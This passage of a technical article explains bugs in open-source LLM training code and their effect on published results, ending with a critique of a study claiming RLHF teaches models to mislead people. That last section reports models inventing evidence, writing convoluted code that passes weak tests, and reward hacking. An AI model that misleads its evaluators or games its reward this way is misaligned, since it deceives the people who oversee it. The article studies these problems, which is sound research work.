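| Only the offloading corrected | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The evidence on the offloading fault is very strong, since correcting it alone raised the average score by 5.1 points, many times the variation between runs. The largest gain, more than nine points, was on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. With both corrections, OpenRLHF and verl agreed to within 0.2 points, which makes another major fault in either library's SFT code unlikely, at least in this setup.

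The averaging fault mattered much less. Correcting it alone added 0.8 points, no more than the variation between runs, and correcting it once the offloading fault had been corrected added another 0.6. With only three runs per version, the gain could be partly luck. The effect is clearer in the training charts, where the loss fluctuated a lot from step to step until the team corrected the averaging. The offloading fault shifted the general level of the loss and made the gradient norm too low. Because the two faults affected the charts differently, the team could check each correction separately.

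### Why new methods appeared to beat the standard one

Developers usually train a reasoning model with SFT on good solutions, then with reinforcement learning. In 2025 several research teams proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage, so the model learns partly from its own attempts and partly from a stronger model's solutions. This makes sense because a model that never solves a hard problem by itself gets no reward to learn from. The teams reported that their methods outperformed both SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

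The comparison was often unintentionally unfair. The new methods were built in verl, so the offloading fault did not affect them. LUFFY's SFT baseline used OpenRLHF with an offloaded DeepSpeed optimizer, so both faults affected it. The other baselines were weak or doubtful for different reasons. Most of the averages below come from the methods' own papers, but the score for ReLIFT, whose paper omits one of the six math benchmarks, comes from a rerun by Limozin and colleagues.

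| Method | How it uses the stronger model's solutions | SFT baseline | Average on six math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds one to seven attempts by the model itself | Both faults | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model can't solve | LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unpublished | 48.8 |
| SRFT | Combines both kinds of loss in every batch | Low learning rate | 53.2 |
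| Prefix-RFT | Gives the model the beginning of a solution to continue | Copied from LUFFY | 51.8 |
| HPT | Uses SFT if all the model's attempts fail | Settings not described | 52.7 |
| Corrected SFT alone | Trains on all of them | | 52.2 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | Trains on all of them first | | 57.0 |

Corrected SFT alone scored higher than three of the five methods. Adding 500 steps of GRPO afterwards raised the average to 57.0, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best of the five.

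Most of SRFT's apparent advantage came from the settings used to train its SFT baseline, not from the software faults. SRFT's developers trained that baseline with a tenth of the learning rate that LUFFY's team used and with batches twice as large. On the six benchmarks used to study the faults, Limozin and colleagues found that SFT scored 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. The better settings reduced SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. Poor settings can therefore weaken a baseline about as much as a serious bug, even when the library is correct.

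The 3.8-point margin is less certain than the existence of the faults, because the team compared its own runs with SRFT's published score and did not rerun SRFT. When the team reran LUFFY, it got 46.3, while LUFFY's paper reports 50.1. That gap is also 3.8 points, so differences between two groups' setups can be as large as the margin. Still, both LUFFY scores are far below the corrected pipeline's 57.0, which also beats every other published average by at least four points.

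The pipeline's lead was also limited to mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT averaged 62.5 and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 59.9. Corrected SFT alone averaged 52.4, below all five mixed-policy methods.

Limozin and colleagues also tried a version with just 50 reinforcement learning steps and a higher learning rate. It averaged 55.6 on the math benchmarks, 2.4 points more than SRFT, and needed a little over half as much computation as LUFFY. By the same estimate, the full 500-step run, which produced the 3.8-point margin, would need about twice as much as LUFFY, so the short run is better evidence that the standard approach is efficient.

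### The larger gap with Llama

The team repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model whose initial training included less mathematics. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 on five math benchmarks, while the best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5. Corrected SFT alone scored 33.9.

This gap mainly shows that Llama needs SFT before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Llama model already earned a reward on about 60% of its attempts when reinforcement learning began. Llama models trained with LUFFY or ReLIFT began near zero and never got above 30% in 500 steps. They had to learn basic mathematical reasoning while receiving very few rewards. The gap does not measure the damage the faults did, because the comparison contains no Llama model trained with the faulty SFT code, and the mixed-policy methods ran in verl without the offloading fault.

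Different prompts may also explain part of the gap. SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT had used a simplified prompt because earlier researchers found that Llama couldn't follow the full one. After correct SFT, Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suggest that inadequate SFT caused the earlier problem, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

They also acknowledge that they studied only mathematics and two fairly small models, and that they ran LUFFY and ReLIFT with one random seed each because of the cost. They could not fully verify the SFT setups behind ReLIFT and HPT, and assumed that both had inherited the same faults. The faults are therefore well established for LUFFY and for Prefix-RFT, which reused LUFFY's baseline, but only probable for ReLIFT and uncertain for HPT.

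The study also doesn't show that mixed-policy training is useless, since it might still help a model that has already been through correct SFT. None of the five teams reported trying this, since they had presented their methods as a replacement for the two-stage approach. The paper includes no responses from those teams, and it names seven more mixed-policy methods whose SFT baselines may need the same check.

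## Reinforcement learning code that departs from the intended objective

What the code should compute is often harder to settle in reinforcement learning than it was for the SFT code, where nobody disputed it. A library may exactly follow a published formula that does something its designers didn't intend. The trainer and the text-generation engine may also assign different probabilities to the same token even though both work properly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined three such problems in PPO and GRPO code, involving the length of answers, the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, and rounding.

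### The GRPO objective

GRPO scores a group of answers to each prompt and adjusts the model to increase J, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write in essentially this form:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β kᵢₜ ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Number of answers to the prompt |
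| Lᵢ | Number of tokens in answer i |
| Aᵢ | Advantage of answer i: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |
| ρᵢₜ | Probability of token t under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer |
| ε | Clipping limit, often 0.2 |
| clip | Replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range |
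| kᵢₜ | Estimate of how far the current model has moved from the frozen reference copy at this token |
| β | Weight of that penalty |

The ratio ρ is necessary because libraries usually generate many answers at once and then spread them over several updates. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches. From the second batch on, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Multiplying by ρ, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the difference.

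Clipping stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. With ε at 0.2, the formula works like this:

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Value of the clipped term | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | The update makes it more likely |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2, a constant | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8, a constant | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | The update makes it less likely |

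A clipped token contributes nothing to learning except through the penalty, because a constant has a gradient of zero. The clipping limit varies widely between projects. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of TRL settings for reproducing published work, gives an ε of 10 for DeepSeek-R1. This puts the upper limit at 11 and the lower limit at −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach because it is never negative. Clipping was practically off in that run, and two teams that both report using GRPO may differ this much in how they clip.

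### Dividing by the length of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. To raise the expected reward, an update should multiply the advantage by the sum of the gradients of those logarithms. GRPO's formula also divides that sum by the answer's length, Lᵢ. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −1/100 in a 100-token answer and −1/1,000 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more than long ones.

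*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. It mattered for more than efficiency, because the division could have caused some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, was learning to reflect on its work.

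To test this, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant. Answers grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, they kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On five math benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO. So the bias explains some of the lengthening, particularly of wrong answers late in training, but not all.

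Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If eight of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles each advantage. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the division roughly quadruples each advantage.

Liu and colleagues then examined the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's training, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's formula does not divide by the length of the answer, but all five implementations did, and such code had done so since before GRPO was published. The researchers suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, which is also the likely origin of the averaging error in SFT.

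Dividing by length is therefore a bug in an implementation of PPO but not in one of GRPO, whose published formula includes the division. If this is a fault in GRPO, it lies in the formula rather than the code. A researcher who compared the two algorithms in one of these libraries would have found the length bias in both and might have concluded that GRPO's formula did not cause it.

A default setting in PPO code has also made that comparison unreliable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a math task when λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but nearly caught up when λ was 1. λ controls how much a reward at the end of an answer counts directly for earlier tokens. At 0.95, this direct influence shrinks by 5% per token, to about 0.6% after 100 tokens, and the rest has to come from the value model's predictions. The default isn't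 a bug, but it suits short answers much better than long chains of reasoning.

The length bias probably does only modest harm in practice. Dr. GRPO used fewer tokens than GRPO and matched its accuracy without clearly exceeding it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which trained models to search for information over many steps, also found no clear gain in performance from Dr. GRPO. The paper does not establish why removing the divisions made so little difference. The bias matters most to people who study the length of a model's reasoning, because it distorts what they measure.

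Users of TRL can now choose among several ways of averaging. Suppose a group contains a right answer of 100 tokens, a wrong one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens. Leaving aside the advantage, each token then has the following weight:

| TRL setting | What the sum over tokens gets divided by | Token in the short wrong answer | Token in the long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grpo` | Each answer's length, then the number of answers | 1/300 | 1/3,000 |
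| `dapo` | The total number of tokens | 1/1,200 | 1/1,200 |
| `dr_grpo` | A constant (here 3,000), then the number of answers | 1/9,000 | 1/9,000 |

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses a token-level average, as does *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a range of open models. This average gives all tokens in a group the same weight, but that weight still depends on the length of the other answers. The constant in Dr. GRPO avoids this dependence. It produces small weights, but a higher learning rate can make up for them.

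These options make it harder to know what a given study did. Hugging Face specifies the averaging method in its recipes for the original GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Its example for DeepSeek-R1 sets neither the averaging method nor the clipping limit, so anyone who copies it gets the installed version's defaults for both. A paper that reports only "GRPO in TRL" does not identify which objective it used. Hugging Face also warns that, with gradient accumulation, one recipe using the `dapo` setting counts only the tokens in the current batch, not the whole accumulated batch. If the warning still applies, that recipe has the same kind of averaging problem that Hugging Face corrected for SFT in 2024.

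### An accurate penalty with the wrong gradient

The last term of the objective, β kᵢₜ, keeps the model near the reference copy. It should do this by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The KL divergence is the average, over the tokens the current model would write, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference.

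A library normally estimates the divergence from the tokens that the model actually wrote. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, compared three estimators in a blog post that many developers have followed. If r is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model, they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The k1 estimator is right on average, but it varies a lot from token to token and can be negative. The k2 estimator varies less but is slightly off on average. The k3 estimator is right on average and usually varies little, so it looks like the best of the three, and GRPO uses it.

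But training uses the gradient of the penalty rather than using its value directly, and an estimator with the right value can have the wrong gradient. Suppose a model chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. A single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of A against B, controls the choice.

| | On token A | On token B | Average value | Average gradient |
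|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | | | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 |

Changing the parameter affects the divergence in two ways: it changes the estimator's value for each token, and it changes how often the model writes A or B. PyTorch computes gradients from tokens that the model has already written, so the gradient includes only the first effect. For k1, the gradient is 0.2 on A, which comes up 80% of the time, and −0.8 on B, which comes up 20% of the time, so it averages to zero. A library that puts k1 into the loss therefore adds random noise to the training but no penalty. The k2 estimator gives the wrong value for the divergence but exactly the right gradient.

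Tang and Munos pointed this out in June 2025 in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, when Munos was at Meta and Tang had recently left the company. They listed TRL, the Allen Institute's Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO among the work the problem might affect. They showed that k3's gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Both divergences are zero when the models agree, so k3 still pulls the model towards the reference. But when a reward pulls the other way, training produces a different model than it would with the intended divergence.

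Their formulas for the two end points show how different the objectives are. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the worse answer ends up with a probability of 27% under the intended objective and 29% under the swapped one. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), its probability is about 0.005% under the intended objective and 4.8% under the swapped one. If the worse answer is harmful, the model would then give it about once in 22,000 attempts under the intended objective and once in 21 under the swapped one. Real training rarely reaches these end points, and a team could choose a different β for each penalty, but the same β can lead to very different behavior under the two objectives.

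The pull towards the reference also differs in strength. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the factors by which the two penalties multiply a token's gradient. If the model has made a token 100 times as likely as it was under the reference, the correct factor is log 100, or 4.6, while k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the token has become 100 times less likely, the correct factor is −4.6 and k3's is −99, which can cause a sudden large update on the rare occasions when the model writes that token. The k3 penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the correct one, when the model has made a token far too likely, which often happens late in RLHF.

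### What the wrong gradient does in practice

In experiments, the effect depends on how far the model is from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems, the correct gradient and k3's gradient gave almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence. The model stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained the eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two models starting far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3's gradient made little progress.

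They found a second shortcut in common code, which is to calculate the penalty token by token. This ignores that the choice of one token affects which tokens come later, and so affects the divergence at those later positions. Including this effect made the imitation faster still.

PPO's traditional method avoids both problems, at least while the model trains on answers it has just written. It subtracts k1 from the reward and treats the result as a fixed number, so the penalty goes through the same calculation as any other reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with several values of β.

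| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Correct gradient? | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable, with lower scores |

At a β of 0.05, putting k1 in the reward gave the Qwen model relative gains over GRPO's method of 6% on the math tests and 19% on college-level science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Part of the gain may come from how strongly each penalty constrained the model, because k1 and k3 differ in strength at the same β and lower values of β generally gave higher scores. The collapses are stronger evidence because they show that a seemingly harmless code change, such as moving k3 from the loss to the reward, can ruin a run.

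Another error appears when the model trains on answers from an earlier version of itself. The clipped part of GRPO's objective corrects for this with the ratio ρ, but the penalty does not. Zhang and colleagues noticed the omission in May 2025 and proposed multiplying k3 by ρ. This also fixes the gradient, because ρ contains the current model's probability, so the gradient PyTorch computes now accounts for how often each token comes up. In the example with tokens A and B, the average gradient changes from 0.300 to the correct 0.222. In the study of the factors above, Kezhao Liu and colleagues found that developers commonly leave out this correction.

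Researchers don't agree on what to call the problem. Zhang and colleagues treat k3 as an estimate of a legitimate, slightly different divergence, with a weight missing. Tang and Munos call its use in the loss a bug. The libraries' code is probably best described as reproducing a mistake in the published method. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, later changed its own penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by ρ to make the gradient unbiased, which makes it hard to defend the original penalty as a deliberate choice.

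Library users can often avoid the problem by choosing the right settings. Shah and colleagues list the settings that produce the correct gradient in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Another library, Prime-RL, seems to have dropped its KL loss. verl also has a "k3+" option that displays k3's value but trains with k2's gradient, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same gradients for the three estimators.

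New methods can reintroduce the problem in another form. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (October 2026) examines a method that squares an expression containing the KL estimate. Even if that estimate is unbiased, using the same sampled tokens for the expression and its derivative biases the gradient. Drawing separate tokens for each fixes this.

### Why the penalty matters more for alignment

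Many current reasoning models are trained without this penalty. In TRL's recipes for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, β is zero, so an error in the penalty has no effect. Zichen Liu and colleagues, who discovered the length bias, explain that omitting the penalty is reasonable when a program checks whether a math answer is right, because the program remains accurate however the model's writing changes. A reward model learned from human preferences is accurate mainly for answers like those it was trained on, which usually came from the reference model or something close to it. The further the language model drifts from the reference model, the more likely it is to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

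Training on human preferences, including much alignment training, therefore relies on the penalty. Teams that use PPO normally get the correct version. But TRL has made PPO experimental, which encourages teams to move the same training to GRPO, where the penalty hardly gets stronger as the model drifts. The run would still look normal, because k3's value on the monitoring chart is accurate on average.

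It is unclear how much this harms alignment. The main experiments by Tang and Munos and by Shah and colleagues used mathematics, puzzles and imitation of another model, and measured scores and divergence. They did not test whether a model trained with the wrong penalty exploits its reward model more often or refuses fewer dangerous requests. Testing this would require only a learned reward model, two versions of the penalty with comparable strength, and human or independent ratings of the results.

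### When the engine and the trainer disagree

The remaining problem can occur even if every formula is right. Most language models use BF16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1. A calculation that passes through dozens of layers rounds many times. If the trainer uses more digits than the text-generation engine, or performs the same steps in a different order, the two get different probabilities from the same parameters.

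Suppose the engine assigns a token a probability of 0.100 and the trainer assigns it 0.128. The code divides the trainer's probability by the engine's and gets a ratio of 1.28, as though training had made the token 28% more likely. If the answer was good and ε is 0.2, clipping removes the token from the update, even though the model hasn't changed.

Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face call this "phantom clipping" in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*. They found the problem while testing a new trainer that generates answers and updates the model at the same time. They used a very easy task in which the reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer, so the model only had to learn to stop immediately. With the default precision, a 600-million-parameter Qwen model failed to learn this in 100 steps.

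The team then varied the precision and the learning rate. The FP32 format has 24 significant binary digits, and the 16-bit FP16 format has 11.

| Stored parameters | Trainer's arithmetic | Engine | Learning rate | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
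| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

More precise arithmetic in the trainer made things worse because the engine didn't use the same precision. The run with BF16 throughout failed because updates of about a millionth are too small to change most parameters stored in that format. In BF16, even adding 0.001 to 1 has no effect. TRL's standard GRPO trainer showed the same pattern, so the new trainer's design was not the cause.

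In the failing run, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 0.076 on average and by up to 3.05. During the first few updates, this difference was larger than the real change in the model. By the third update, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the matching run that learned. The paper also estimates that rounding pushes about 18% of tokens outside the clipping range, but the measured 13.5% is a better guide because the estimate counts both ends of the range, and only one end stops learning for any given token.

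Discrepancies were largest for rare tokens, at up to 50 times those for common tokens. The model could still learn to make the end-of-answer marker more likely, but it had trouble learning to avoid everything else. Because the model hardly improved, the engine kept producing the same kind of answers, so the next batch had the same problem.

### Finding the cause

The team spent much of the investigation ruling out other plausible explanations. One was that the trainer's more precise arithmetic might have produced a gradient that didn't suit the engine's less precise model. To test this, Dirhoussi and colleagues left the gradient calculation unchanged and altered only the ratio. They fixed the ratio at 1 in one run and calculated it from an extra pass in BF16 in another. The model learned both times, so the gradient calculation was not the cause.

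The wrong ratios stopped the model from learning because they triggered clipping. An early analysis had seemed to support another explanation, that they gave some tokens too much weight and others too little, because errors in the ratio were correlated with the advantage. The team then raised ε from 0.2 to 10, which practically switched off clipping but left the wrong weights in place, and the model learned about as well as in the matching run. DeepSeek's ε of 10 for R1 would have given that model the same protection, whether or not DeepSeek chose it for this reason.

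SFT has no ratio between two programs' probabilities and no clipping, so the same rounding adds only a little noise there.

A design choice makes this numerical limit harmful, though no single line of code is wrong. The default precision was still a poor choice for this combination of trainer and engine. The failure was obvious on such a simple task, but on a hard one a researcher might see the reward barely rise and conclude that the method doesn't work, or raise the learning rate until it works, without learning the reason. The diagnosis comes from one small model and one artificial task, so it doesn't show how often phantom clipping spoils real runs.

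### Remedies for the mismatch

Dirhoussi and colleagues at Hugging Face credit Qi and colleagues with noticing earlier that mismatched probabilities destabilize training. In 2025, Qi and colleagues traced the instability to BF16 rounding and removed it by using FP16 in both programs. The Hugging Face team also recommends FP16 first, where hardware and software support it. Its default advice is to store the parameters in FP32 but do the arithmetic in BF16, as many training programs already do. Turning off clipping worked on the toy task, but on harder tasks it would also remove a protection against excessive updates.

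Other researchers accept the mismatch and correct for it. In truncated importance sampling, the trainer recalculates the old probabilities itself, so the ratio being clipped compares two probabilities from the same program. It then multiplies each token's update by the trainer's old probability divided by the engine's, up to a maximum. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.03 and the engine gives it 0.01, the factor is 3, but a maximum of 2 would cap it at 2. Masked importance sampling, the approach behind IcePop, drops such a token instead of capping its factor.

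Developers must also choose whether to correct each token or the whole answer. Correcting the whole answer is right on average, because it accounts for how an early discrepancy changes what the model writes afterwards. But an answer's factor is the product of its tokens' factors, so small errors compound. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a factor of 1.001, the answer's factor would be about 2.7. In practice the errors partly cancel, but long answers can still get extreme factors, so these methods need a maximum or a mask.

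According to Hugging Face, TRL applies a correction of this kind by default when it generates answers with vLLM, and users can choose whether it truncates or masks, and whether it works on tokens or whole answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a more selective approach. DeepSeek compares the current model's probabilities with those the engine reported when it wrote the answer. If they differ too much and the answer has a negative advantage, DeepSeek leaves the whole answer out of the update. This catches both rounding differences and answers from an outdated copy of the model, and DeepSeek found that it prevented instability in some training runs.

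## A safety study whose result depended on truncated inputs

The faults in DeepSpeed and in the GRPO penalty affected how software calculated an update, and researchers measured most of the damage in math scores. Training can also go wrong earlier, when code prepares the text that a model reads. This happened in a well-known safety study, which reported that ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. The model had to answer questions about long stories, but the code gave it less than a tenth of an average story.

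### What the study reported

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, investigated the familiar worry that RLHF might teach a model to be convincing instead of correct, because it rewards answers that people approve of and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by training them on bad behavior. Wen and colleagues tested whether the same thing would happen by accident under what they called "a standard RLHF pipeline". They presented the paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

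The first of their two tasks was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average and two possible answers, and the model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The team started with Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and trained each with SFT and then with PPO in trlX, the library that stopped changing in January 2024. For reading they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the model earned the reward if its program passed the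 problem's two easiest tests. This imitated a hurried reviewer, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

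| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved an answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| How often people judged wrongly | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| How often people accepted a wrong answer | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to Wen and colleagues, which is probably within chance variation. The last row of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the later model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

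The evaluators' comments partly showed how the models misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the later version's inventions were more believable, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The later programs were more tangled in structure, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also checked their RLHF code by training another version of each model with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that the code worked. This is a useful test for a broken PPO implementation, but it replaces the usual reward, so it can't show whether the usual reward model has the information it needs.

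### What the model had been given to read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report finding the problem while trying to build on the study. Fluri had begun the work as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The three reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the original team's published SFT model chose B 88.5% of the time.

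A model can get about half of a balanced two-choice test right by always choosing B. The three researchers read the code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still made the answer unambiguous. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases it did not. GPT-4o chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full story, so it was capable of the task. The estimate is still approximate, because the standard was strict and a good reader could guess some answers from the wording of the options.

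The truncation limited how much the model could improve. Suppose it could answer 13% of the questions from the text and had to guess the rest. If it got all of those 13% right and half of its guesses, it would score 13 + 87/2, or 56.5%. Training could therefore have raised accuracy only slightly above the starting level of about 52%, whether or not RLHF encourages deception.

The reward model received even less information, because the code left the story out of its input. It received only the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, so it could judge whether the argument sounded right but could not tell an invented quotation from a real one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories.

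The paper doesn't mention that the code shortened the stories. An appendix table omits the story from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. A reader therefore couldn't have known what the omission meant.

The limits were milder in the programming task. The code allowed 384 tokens each for the problem and the program, which cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have favored dense programs that people find hard to read. This is possible, but the reward came from running the program on two tests, so it did not depend on a judge that had not been given the problem. The critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result. That result is still fairly credible, although it relied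 on only ten evaluators and has weaker statistical support (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading experiment).

### Giving the model the whole story

Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the original team had to shorten many of the stories, but their limit was 8.5 times lower than the model's. Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model.

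They made other changes at the same time. The language model now had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. They gave the reward model new instructions to judge whether the answer was correct, and those instructions marked which quotations matched the story word for word. They also adjusted the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see its effect. They kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

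| Run | Language model | Story shown to the language model | Story shown to the reward model | Accuracy during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens | None | Fell slightly while the reward rose |
| Corrected | Llama-3.1-8B | All of it | All of it | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened | None | Stayed near chance |

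The team's training charts for the corrected run show a rise from 36% to 70% instead. Guessing on a two-choice test should score about 50%, so the starting figure is probably that low because some early answers were cut off before the model named a letter. Either way, the improvement was large, and the model's answers became fairly balanced between A and B.

The most informative comparison is between the second and third runs, which differ only in access to the story. It strongly suggests that missing text kept the original reading model from becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues had attributed the lack of improvement to RLHF itself.

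Chandna and colleagues go further and attribute the reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task properly) entirely to the missing information. Their ablation doesn't support this. It had the same missing information as the original, yet accuracy no longer fell during training, so the new model or the new instructions, which they didn't test separately, must have made some difference. Their definition of reward hacking is also rather narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. The original study claimed that people approve of more answers while accuracy stays about the same, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance could still fit that description.

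They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more of the corrected model's wrong answers. A model given the whole story might make fewer mistakes but still produce more persuasive arguments for the remaining ones. The new experiments also cover only one of the three original setups. Each corrected run took eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and the team had a small academic budget. Chandna and colleagues argue that this study is weak evidence of how often training on human approval encourages deception in normal RLHF, but they don't dispute that it can.

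### The original team's reply

Wen's team had discussed the criticism with the three researchers before publication and did not accept it. The team replied that it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. People who supervise AI systems often lack the time to check a long document, and a reward model that had read everything would not represent them. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, and the study's evaluators had three. Other researchers who study how people can oversee more capable systems have also given their judges less information than the model.

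The team also distinguished between designing a flawed reward and designing a deceptive model. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or written a reward for deception. Nearly every practical reward has weaknesses that a model can exploit, including reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. If using such a reward counted as deliberately inducing deception, hardly any RLHF experiment could count as natural. Moreover, the evaluators could look at the passage, which the reward model could not see. The model misled them even though it had never trained against people with that advantage.

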